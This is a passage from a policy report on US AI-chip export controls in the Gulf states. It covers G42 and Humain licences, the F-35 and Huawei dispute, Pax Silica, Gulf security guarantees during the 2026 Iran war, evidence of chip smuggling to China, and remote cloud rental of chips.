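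American ownership doesn't guarantee that a provider will refuse Chinese customers. Cloud companies want to fill their data centres, and for a long time renting chips to a Chinese company could be legal, which is why BIS wrote its November 2026 rule on remote access. These companies are supposed to control who uses the chips, but they also lobby Washington to approve more Gulf sales because they have a commercial interest in them.

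Using this control can also drive customers away. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. A Gulf ministry that saw an American company cut off service to a neighbouring state would have a similar reason to keep its most important work elsewhere.

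American companies' data centres in the Gulf are also exposed to attack. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, unidentified objects struck an Amazon data centre in the UAE and set it on fire. A month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Gulf rulers may see an advantage in this exposure, because an American president has more reason to defend a country where American companies have expensive property.

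### The F-35 and Huawei

In its dispute with the UAE over F-35 fighters, Washington tried to use a weapons sale to get Chinese equipment removed. In November 2020, soon after the UAE established relations with Israel, the Trump administration told Congress that it planned to sell the Emiratis 50 of the jets for $10.4 billion, as part of a package with drones and munitions worth about $23.4 billion. The UAE signed on 20 January 2021, hours before Joe Biden became president.

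The Biden administration reviewed the sale of F-35s to the UAE and agreed to continue it, with conditions. American officials feared that Huawei equipment near Emirati air bases could help China collect information about the jets. They wanted the UAE to remove Huawei from its networks within about four years, before the first jets arrived. Emirati officials replied that they would need an affordable replacement.

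There were obstacles besides Huawei. The two governments disagreed about how freely the UAE could use the jets, and the United States had promised to preserve Israel's military advantage. American intelligence agencies separately suspected that China was building a military facility at Khalifa Port, near Abu Dhabi. The Emiratis stopped the work after the United States complained, though they denied that it was military.

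In December 2021 the UAE agreed to buy 80 Rafale fighters from France and, within two weeks, suspended the F-35 talks. It cited technical requirements, limits on its sovereignty, and cost. The mobile operators e& and du kept Huawei as a supplier. The UAE has continued to buy from France since then. *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal* (Rahman and Rose, 2026) reports a further agreement in October 2026.

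American pressure partly succeeded. It stopped the building work at the port and kept the F-35 away from a network that worried the Pentagon, but it did not remove Huawei, and France got the aircraft order. Several other disputes were also holding up the F-35 sale, so the UAE might not have received the jets even if it had replaced all its Huawei equipment.

Washington later got more by pressing G42 over chips than it had by pressing the UAE over the F-35, and G42 agreed to sell its Chinese investments. The UAE could buy a less advanced but capable fighter instead of the F-35, but G42 had no similar substitute for large numbers of Nvidia chips. Washington was also asking for much less, since selling shares is easier than rebuilding two national phone networks. G42 would also receive the chips itself, whereas in the F-35 case the air force would have received the jets while the phone companies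 paid for new equipment.

Saudi Arabia's case may show whether the United States still attaches its old condition about Huawei to F-35 sales. Trump said in November 2025 that he would sell the kingdom the jets, even though Huawei supplies its largest mobile operator. If the United States delivers them without demanding anything about Huawei, Emirati officials could reasonably conclude that the condition was always negotiable.

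### Guarantees, and what they were worth in the war

Qatar has the most explicit American security promise in the Gulf. On 9 September 2025 Israel, another American partner, bombed Hamas leaders in Doha, about 30 kilometres from the American air base at Al Udeid. Three weeks later Trump signed an executive order declaring that the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American peace and security, and promising a response that could include military force. But the Senate has not approved the promise as a treaty, so another president could revoke it unilaterally.

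Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States in November 2025. Trump also said he would name the kingdom a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes some military cooperation easier but does not commit the United States to fight. Riyadh had sought a treaty with a firm defence commitment. The UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner does not commit the United States to protect it either.

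The war of 2026 tested these arrangements within months. Iran attacked targets in all six Gulf states, according to Axios' *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads* (2026). Trump's order did not deter Iran from attacking Qatar. It may have had little chance of doing so, because the United States was already bombing Iran and could no longer use the threat of starting to deter it.

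The United States' most useful contribution was air defence. By early March, Emirati forces, relying partly on American systems, had intercepted 755 of 812 drones (93%), but the other 57 hit the country. By late April, the Emirati defence ministry had counted about 550 missiles and more than 2,200 drones, according to Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026).

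Interceptors are an even tighter constraint than chips. Defenders often fire two at each incoming ballistic missile. At that rate, 550 missiles would require 1,100 interceptors, while Lockheed Martin delivered only about 620 of its latest Patriot interceptors to all customers in 2025. The UAE also used other systems, so it did not need that many Patriot interceptors. Still, Washington could put substantial pressure on a Gulf government by sending it fewer interceptors. It could also send too few unintentionally, if American forces needed them first.

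Israel helped fill the gap. Axios reported that it sent the UAE an Iron Dome air-defence battery and Israeli soldiers to operate it. *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, also mentions reports that Israel supplied a surveillance system and a laser weapon. These systems made the UAE less dependent on American forces, but it remained aligned with the United States.

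The UAE also appears to have attacked Iran. i24NEWS's *UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that the UAE coordinated its strikes with the United States and Israel and began them in the first days of the war. Energy Connects' *UAE Is Said to Have Hit Iran Earlier in War* quotes an unnamed source who said the strikes took place before and after the ceasefire of 8 April. One was in response to an Iranian attack on a petrochemical plant.

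Washington then rewarded the UAE. When BIS eased the chip controls in July, it credited the country with "a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the war. BIS also cited the two governments' AI agreement of May 2025, so the war may have sped up or widened a concession that was already coming. Later that month the two countries set up a joint military AI task force (Combs, *UAE and US to develop AI military applications*, 2026). In October the United States approved a $1 billion sale of rocket guidance systems to the UAE (CNA, *US approves $1 billion arms sale to UAE*, 2026).

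Saudi Arabia was more cautious. The Emirati strikes caused tension with Riyadh over the risk of a wider war, according to i24NEWS. In August the Saudis signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan in Mecca. The three governments described it as based on collective deterrence but not as a military arrangement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Saudi Arabia, Turkey, and Pakistan have signed a key defense agreement* (2026). Riyadh had already signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan eight days after the Israeli strike on Doha. Neither Turkey nor Pakistan can replace American missile defence, but Riyadh seems to want other partners in case Washington fails to act.

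### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Washington also offers membership in Pax Silica, the group it launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The United States and six allies signed its founding declaration, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Qatar joined on 12 January and the UAE two days later.

Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* describes the declaration as non-binding, which means no member gains a legal right to chips. In the text, which the Government of Lithuania has published, members promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. The text also calls for cooperation in keeping sensitive technology and infrastructure out of the wrong hands.

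The UAE hoped that joining the US-led Pax Silica programme would raise its standing. Its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, told The National (*UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*, 2026) that membership confirmed the country as a trusted partner. He also expected quicker American reviews of Emirati investments. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) describes the programme as part of an American effort to stop allies from working with China.

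Pax Silica has political uses for Washington beyond chips. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of it, said that bringing Israel and Qatar into one group would speed up diplomatic normalisation between them. Qatar does not formally recognise Israel, which had bombed Doha four months earlier.

On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it identifies two things to protect:

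- Sensitive technologies, including materials, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity that could give an adversary a military or economic advantage.
- Critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks, communications systems and digital platforms.

The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in the economy, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and security and resilience.

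The UAE and Qatar were the only Gulf signatories to the declaration, alongside the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The declaration warns of hostile control over communications systems and of exposed data. Washington associates these dangers with Huawei, which supplies mobile operators in the UAE and Qatar, so signing is awkward for both. But the reported terms don't name Huawei or set a date for removing any equipment, so a government can sign them without changing its phone network.

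China objected anyway. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle". The UAE and Qatar thus risked annoying Beijing by signing an agreement that does not guarantee them more chips.

Saudi Arabia did not sign on to Pax Silica. Helberg said in January that talks about its membership were at an early stage. He also said it already had a large AI agreement with the United States, according to Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*. Riyadh may see little reason to accept a group's principles when it can negotiate directly. It may also want to avoid a group that includes Israel, which it does not recognise, or one that Beijing considers hostile. No public evidence shows which reason matters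 most.

Bahrain came closer to joining Pax Silica, signing a statement on AI opportunities at the group's June summit, but had not yet become a member, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Its absence is a little surprising, since it has perhaps the closest military ties to Washington of any Gulf state. Sharing a group with Israel cannot be the obstacle, because Bahrain recognises Israel.

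The table compares what the six states have received. American favours don't come as a single package.

| State | Advanced chips | American security arrangement | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No licence for listed recipients | Major Defense Partner, 2024 | Yes |
| Qatar | Licence needed | Executive order on its defence, 2025 | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence needed | Strategic Defense Agreement, 2025 | No |
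| Bahrain | Licence needed | Agreement to consult if attacked, 2023 | No |
| Kuwait | Licence needed | Major non-NATO ally, 2004 | No |
| Oman | Licence needed | Access to bases since 1980 | No |

### Do looser licences spend leverage or build it?

Looser licences arguably reduce American leverage, because Washington cannot easily take back a chip. Before a shipment, American officials can ask the buyer to drop a Chinese supplier or accept an inspector, but afterwards they can only threaten future supplies. The July rule removes some of these chances to bargain by exempting Emirati government agencies with no expiry date, although Huawei still supplies the country's mobile operators.

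Concessions to one Gulf state can also weaken Washington's bargaining position with the others. If the UAE got its exemption without removing Huawei from its phone networks, Saudi Arabia can ask why it should do more. And once American companies have spent billions of dollars on data centres in Abu Dhabi, they will depend on the UAE as well, and will lobby against any policy that leaves those data centres short of chips.

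Defenders of the looser rules argue that each sale gives a Gulf partner more to lose from a cut-off. A country with hundreds of thousands of American chips has trained its engineers on Nvidia's software, sold computing power to customers and built power stations to run the chips. Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that Nvidia's relationship with the region was now "solid and institutional", because its deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments.

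A threat to stop chip sales loses much of its force as a Gulf buyer nears its goal, but Washington keeps some leverage indefinitely because chips age and must be replaced. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Gulf company plans to own 500,000 chips and buys 100,000 a year. If Washington stops sales after the first year, the company is 80% short of its goal. After the fourth year, it is only 20% short. Once the company has all 500,000, if each chip lasts five years, it must still buy 100,000 a year to replace old ones. Washington's remaining leverage works slowly, because a year after a cut-off the company would still have 80% of its chips.

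American control works much faster through cloud companies, since Oracle or Microsoft can close an account the same day. That is a good reason to allow American operators more chips than Gulf-owned operators, and the July rule partly does this by setting no expiry date on the American operators' exemption. The open-ended exemption for Emirati government agencies is harder to defend because those agencies, which include the armed forces, may run the chips themselves.

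Both arguments depend on Gulf governments trusting Washington to keep its word. BIS issued the July rule without public consultation and could reverse it the same way. This makes a threat to withdraw the exemption credible but also makes the exemption less reliable, especially while some members of Congress are pressing for tighter chip laws. A government that fears losing its supply whatever it does has little reason to make sacrifices for Washington and some reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve.

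The evidence so far slightly favours offering chips with conditions attached. G42 and Humain made their concessions because each wanted more American chips than it had, while the UAE kept Huawei when the United States offered jets it could do without. The United States seems to have leverage when it can supply something a partner still wants and cannot get elsewhere, which is a reason to approve chips in stages.

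G42's April 2027 deadline is the next example of that approach. If BIS extends the exemption without any real change at the company, other Gulf states will learn that they can ignore such deadlines. Letting the exemption lapse and then refusing licences would teach them that even a country that fought alongside the United States can lose its supply of chips.

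## Have controlled chips reached China through the Gulf?

Some probably have, but nobody has shown it publicly. No publicly known American conviction, indictment or penalty involves AI chips going to China through a Gulf state, while several involve chips going through Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. But the UAE has long been a transit point for other restricted goods. Morgan Lewis notes that when BIS eased its rules for the country in July 2026, it cited Emirati commitments to protect American technology from diversion.

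The table ranks the public evidence from strongest to weakest. "Blacklisted" means that BIS put a company on its Entity List.

| Kind of evidence | AI chips to China through the Gulf | AI chips to China through Southeast Asia | Other goods or technology through the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions and guilty pleas | None known | Taiwanese broker, 2026 | Exporter of electronics to Iran, sentenced in 2023 |
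| Indictments and arrests | None known | Super Micro case; four men in a Florida case | Heads of two Iranian technology companies, 2025 and 2026 |
| Official findings | None known | Megaspeed and six others blacklisted, 2026 | Companies blacklisted over Iran and Russia |
| Reporting from documents or named people | None known | Several investigations | Many, mostly on Iran and Russia |
| Anonymous claims | One source, January 2025 | Many | G42 technology said to have reached Huawei in 2022 |
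| Inference from trade data | None known | Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales; Malaysian shipping records | Rise in electronics exports to Russia after 2022 |

### One anonymous source

The only direct allegation about AI chips and the Gulf dates from January 2025, when the US Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used restricted chips. A person familiar with the matter said organised smuggling had been "tracked out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates", according to The Standard's *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips source says*. The source did not say how many chips were involved or name any Emirati company.

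Later cases supported the claim about Malaysia and Singapore, which makes the source somewhat more believable on the UAE. But the three countries may not have been equally important. The source could have meant thousands of chips through Malaysia and a few dozen through Dubai.

### G42, Huawei and the missiles

A more serious allegation against a Gulf company concerns software rather than chips. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei. China then reportedly used it to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. According to two sources cited in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. American officials believed the technology would give Chinese fighter jets more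 time to target American ones in a war over Taiwan.

The sources did not establish that G42 knew what the Chinese military would do with the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, called the report unconfirmed but still urged the government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee have also written about intelligence concerns over G42. Both repeat the allegation without adding evidence for it.

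G42 had responded to wider worries about its Chinese ties two years earlier. In November 2023 the New York Times reported American fears that the company could pass advanced technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, according to The Decoder. The next month G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would drop Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said, according to Fortune (2023). G42 also promised to remove Huawei equipment from its networks before Microsoft invested in it. These promises concerned future conduct, so they don't establish what happened in 2022.

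If the missile report is true, it is a good reason to distrust G42's judgement at the time, but it is much weaker evidence of chip smuggling. An engineer can send software abroad in seconds without a customs declaration, whereas somebody has to buy, pack and ship a server. The UAE also did not yet fall under the chip licence requirement in 2022.

### The UAE route to Iran and Russia

There is much better evidence that traders have used the UAE to get restricted electronics to Iran. In 2023 an American court sentenced Kambiz Attar Kashani to 30 months in prison for sending technology to Iran, including to its central bank, through two front companies in the UAE.

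Two more recent cases rest on allegations. In July 2025 the Department of Justice announced charges against Ostovari, the head of a Tehran engineering company. Prosecutors say that from 2018 to 2025 he and others obtained computer processors, railway signalling equipment and other electronics for Iran through two UAE companies he controlled. A judge released him on a $1.3 million bond to await trial.

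The other case involves Jamshid Ghomi, a dual American and Iranian citizen who was arrested in June 2026. The Department of Justice's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge* (2026) alleges that he bought networking equipment more than 400 times between 2011 and 2015 and had it sent to intermediaries in the UAE. His customers allegedly included Iran's nuclear and military establishments. According to The Washington Times (2026), officials also say that he used Emirati front companies to conceal his role and at least twice hid American computer equipment in larger shipments.

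The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly blacklisted UAE companies. In April 2024 it added two to its Entity List. The rule's reasons included moving controlled items through the UAE to Iran, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In September 2025, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 entities, including 23 in China and two in the UAE. One of the two UAE companies was a trading company that had diverted controlled items to Iran and Russia, according to Crowell & Moring (2025). BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added another UAE entry that October. BIS did not name a Saudi intermediary in any of these cases.

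The UAE suits this trade for ordinary commercial reasons. Dubai has one of the world's busiest ports, a major cargo airport and free zones where foreigners can set up companies quickly. It also has large Iranian and Russian business communities. Traders already in this business could in principle handle AI chips too, and a few boxes of cards would look like any other computer parts.

Still, Iran and Russia turned to Dubai partly because they had few other places to buy. Chinese buyers had many other options, including Hong Kong, where many electronics traders already worked, and Southeast Asian countries with large data-centre industries. The UAE's record makes small-scale smuggling of AI chips plausible, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many may have been smuggled.

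### Why the known cases are in Southeast Asia

Until November 2026 smugglers had a good reason to prefer Malaysia or Singapore to Dubai, because American companies could generally ship AI chips to those two countries without a licence. Shipments to the Gulf states had required one since November 2023. A front company in Sharjah would have had to get a licence from BIS or lie about the contents of the shipment to receive any AI servers.

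EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. They left the United States with paperwork that seemed valid because neither destination required a licence. The five cases have 14 defendants and involve front companies, altered packaging and transit through Southeast Asia.

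In the largest case, the Department of Justice charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, in early 2026. Prosecutors say the three sent about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was passing them on to China, and showed inspectors dummy machines in place of the missing ones. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, although prosecutors believe most of the $2.5 billion worth did. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. A Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, and the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

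Smaller cases follow similar routes. Four men arrested in November 2025 allegedly shipped chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fortune (2025). A Houston company and its owner have pleaded guilty to smuggling in an investigation in which the Department of Justice announced it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California technology company owner.

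In a separate case, Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use Dell and Super Micro servers, in transactions worth $390 million. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators were still trying to find out whether they had gone further, according to Fortune (2025).

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the most useful comparison for the Gulf because, like G42 and Humain, it is a cloud company with real data centres. The Singapore company changed its name from 7Road International in March 2023 as it moved into AI computing, according to Reuters' *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a spy scandal* (2026).

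Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves roughly 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of those could have been in storage or in transit, so the gap doesn't prove that they went to China. Epoch AI, which used these Bloomberg figures, allowed for anywhere from none to all 50,000 having gone there.

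American investigators opened an inquiry in 2024. In November 2026, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, citing a "significant risk" that they could divert chips to unauthorised users. *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026) reports that the United States also suspects a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, of spying for China. The New York Times reported that she had been in contact with China's main spy agency for more than a year. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025.

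BIS describes a risk, which is easier to establish than a completed shipment. The case still shows that missing chips can be harder to notice when a data centre is full of working ones. A cloud company that buys 136,000 chips looks like a good customer until someone counts them and finds some missing, whereas a small shell company that buys 10,000 looks odd immediately.

A large Gulf cloud company could hide a loss of chips in the same way, but it would have to explain the loss to BIS when it next needed a licence. Megaspeed did not need a licence when it bought the chips for its Malaysian data centres.

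### What trade figures can show

Researchers sometimes infer smuggling when a country buys more chips than it seems to need. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) note that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. They suspect that a reasonable share of the chips went to China, because only about 300 AI companies had been founded in all of Southeast Asia since 2013.

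This is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia records such sales by where it sends the bill, and says most products billed to Singapore go elsewhere. An American company could pay through its Singapore office for servers it installs in Texas.

Individual shipping records are better evidence because they give investigators a company and a date to check. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, found two consignments that a Malaysian logistics company exported in February and March 2025 with labels mentioning Nvidia's A100 and H100. The labels could be wrong, but the group traced the consignments towards an AI centre in the Chinese city of Chengdu. Nobody seems to have published similar evidence about shipments from a Gulf port.

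### How many chips reached China?

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That would have been about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, although their estimates of this share range from 1% to 40%.

They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, front companies operate as cloud providers, buy much larger numbers and send some on. They guessed a range for each unknown, such as the number of sellers and how many chips each one handles, then ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. They extrapolated from press reports and online listings, and they warn that the result is not a count of confirmed cases.

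Epoch AI's newer estimate, which covers the period through the end of 2025, has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100 equivalents measure computing power, so a chip more powerful than an H100 counts as more than one. The median is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached that figure from two directions:

- It added up alleged diversions, about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for exaggerated reports and undetected cases. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of diversion had come to light. This gave a median of about 530,000.
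- It estimated how many vendors were selling smuggled chips inside China and how much each one sold. This gave about 700,000.

The agreement between the two results offers little reassurance, because the ranges around them are so wide that they were very likely to overlap. Epoch AI's method also borrows heavily from the CNAS model, so the two estimates are not independent. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure and arrived at 452,000.

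None of the 12 alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list has been traced to the Gulf. But Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 89% of the computing power on that list, so a single large discovery in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would greatly increase the Gulf's share.

### Prices and the January 2026 rule

Smugglers can make a good profit. Epoch AI suggests that chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported case, a broker paid about $180 million for 4,800 chips and sold them for $230 million, a mark-up of 28%. In another, about 2,000 chips sold for roughly twice what they cost. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 weren't much more expensive than those bought legally in the United States, so the premium has probably varied with supply. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, so people abroad bear most of the legal risk.

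Buyers pay these prices because the legal alternatives are much worse. In mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training as the best chip American companies could legally export to China, and two or three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip.

The January 2026 rule narrowed the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer, faster Blackwell chips do not. The exporter has to show that American customers won't face delays, and it can send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipments. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the exporter must list the chips' remote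 users in China and several other countries.

A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for them, so the premium on that generation should fall. It still has a reason to smuggle if it wants Blackwell chips, has ties to the military or doesn't want to tell Washington who its customers are. Beijing can also limit legal imports, as it did with Nvidia's earlier H20 chip after the United States allowed sales to resume.

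The rule covers exports to China from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports from other countries, so the rule does not open a legal route through the Gulf. Nvidia could apply to send 1,000 H200s from California to Shanghai with some hope of approval, but a Riyadh company that wanted to sell 1,000 used ones to the same buyer would probably be refused. BIS also presumes refusal for a Chinese company's office in Dubai. This may frustrate Gulf owners who want to sell old chips, because the largest group of eager buyers is Chinese.

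Dent (2026) observed in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* that smuggling has continued since the rule changed. According to EconoTimes, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers reached China. The servers contained B300s, which are Blackwell chips well above the limit.

Legal sales bring problems too. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that both had empty offices and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. A buyer that can get approval despite such a record does not need a Gulf intermediary.

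### What a small loss would be worth

G42 and Humain each received approval for up to 35,000 GB300 chips in November 2025. Epoch AI's case figures imply that a Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, and Nvidia typically puts 72 GB300s in a rack. If 1% of one company's full 35,000 chips reached China, that would be 350 chips, equivalent to about 875 H100s and enough to fill about five racks. At 5%, it would be 1,750 chips, equivalent to about 4,400 H100s and enough to fill about 24 racks.

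| Share lost | Chips | H100 equivalents | Full racks | Compared with Epoch AI's median for all smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 350 | 875 | About 5 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1,750 | 4,375 | About 24 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 35,000 | 87,500 | About 486 | 13% |

Even a 5% loss would add little to China's total supply, but it could matter a great deal to one laboratory. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. The 1,750 missing chips would have about twice that cluster's computing power, and the 350 would have less than half of it.

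The seller's incentive looks weaker. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, 1,750 chips would cost $87.5 million, and reselling them at 1.5 to 2 times that price would bring a profit of roughly $44 million to $88 million. To earn that, Humain would be risking its licence for $1.75 billion worth of chips and any hope of getting the hundreds of thousands more it wants. Smuggling would be a foolish company policy, but a dishonest manager or contractor might still try it, because he could keep some of the profit while his employer lost the licence.

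He would also have trouble moving the goods. A single AI card weighs a kilogram or two and fits into an ordinary server, so a dealer can sell ten of them to ten different buyers. A server with eight chips weighs more than 100 kilograms, but two people with a trolley can move it, and most data centres can run it. Many of the known cases involve servers like these.

Loose cards and small servers, including older ones that a Gulf company is replacing, are more likely to be diverted than new racks such as the GB300. A GB300 rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling and more than 100 kilowatts of power. Its 72 chips work together through switches and cabling built into the rack. A thief could take it apart, but the buyer would then need the switches, the cooling equipment and engineers who could reassemble it. Someone at the data centre would also notice that the rack was missing.

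### What the absence of public cases shows

The lack of known Gulf cases is decent evidence that the Gulf was not a main route for smuggled chips up to 2025. Suppose investigators traced ten unrelated smuggling schemes and were equally likely to catch a scheme wherever it ran. If 30% of all schemes ran through the Gulf, the chance that none of the ten did would be only about 3%. If 5% did, the chance would be about 60%. The lack of cases is therefore evidence against a large Gulf share, but we can't use it to tell a small share from zero.

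Investigators may be more likely to catch smugglers in some places than in others. They have concentrated on Southeast Asia, and one discovery there tends to lead to others. Even so, Grunewald and Fist report that a single BIS officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and they warn that missing data does not prove there is no smuggling. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect.

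Some investigations may never have become public. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source saying that cases "died inside Commerce", and reports that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. If that is right, the number of BIS cases partly reflects decisions in Washington.

The Iran cases show that a UAE scheme can go unprosecuted for years. Ostovari's alleged scheme began seven years before his indictment, and some of Ghomi's alleged purchases were made 15 years before his arrest. Washington approved the first big shipments to G42 and Humain only in November 2025, so any theft from them would probably not have reached court yet.

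The Gulf also had fewer chips to steal before then. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. By Epoch AI's measure, that is about 7,000 H100s, or 1% of Epoch's estimate for all smuggling. Other companies had chips too, and smugglers could have sent boxes through Dubai without declaring them, but it would still have been hard for 50,000 chips to go missing in the Gulf. Chinese companies that could legally rent computing power there also had less reason to steal the hardware.

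In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Smugglers who relied on routes through those countries now have a reason to look elsewhere. A front company in Dubai would still need a licence, but the Gulf will soon hold far more chips than it did when smugglers chose those routes.

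## Can Chinese companies use American chips that stay in the Gulf?

Yes, they can rent the chips over a network. US export rules did little to stop this until 19 November 2026, when an American licence became necessary to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That amount is too little to build a leading model but enough for a lot of useful work. The best-documented rentals took place in Southeast Asia and northern Europe rather than the Gulf.

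### How a rental works

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou rents 1,000 H100s from a data-centre company in Riyadh for three months. At a hypothetical $2.50 per chip per hour, it will pay about $5.4 million, much less than the chips would cost to buy.

The Riyadh company opens an account and sends digital keys to the developer's engineers, who log in from Hangzhou, install their own software and upload their training data. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 13 hours. Video takes up far more space, so some customers fly it in on hard drives.

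Then the training run starts. Software divides the data among the chips, each chip works out how the model's weights should change to reduce errors, and the chips combine their results before starting the next batch. This repeats day and night for weeks. The engineers monitor the run from China, restart it when a chip fails and save copies of the model. Staff in Riyadh can see how busy the chips are and how much power they use, but they normally can't tell whether the model is for customer service or drone guidance.

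When training ends, the engineers download the weights. An ordinary business connection of 1 gigabit a second can transfer them in under an hour, even for a model as large as Humain's humain-m3. The developer then closes its account and runs the model in China, on far fewer chips than it needed for training.

### Why controls on shipments missed it

US export controls mostly govern who may receive an item. In this example, the Saudi company received the chips and kept them, so BIS had already made its decision when it licensed the sale. Only data crossed the border afterwards, and the data and the finished model weights belonged to the Chinese developer.

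In an advisory opinion of January 2009, long before anyone trained large models through the cloud, BIS concluded that its rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Soon after the first chip controls, Chinese companies were renting access to chips they could not buy. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, citing Financial Times reporting, says that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, could not buy Nvidia's A100 but could still rent it through cloud providers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

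Washington was slow to respond. In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence to sell chips to a cloud company if they knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but suppliers rarely know this.

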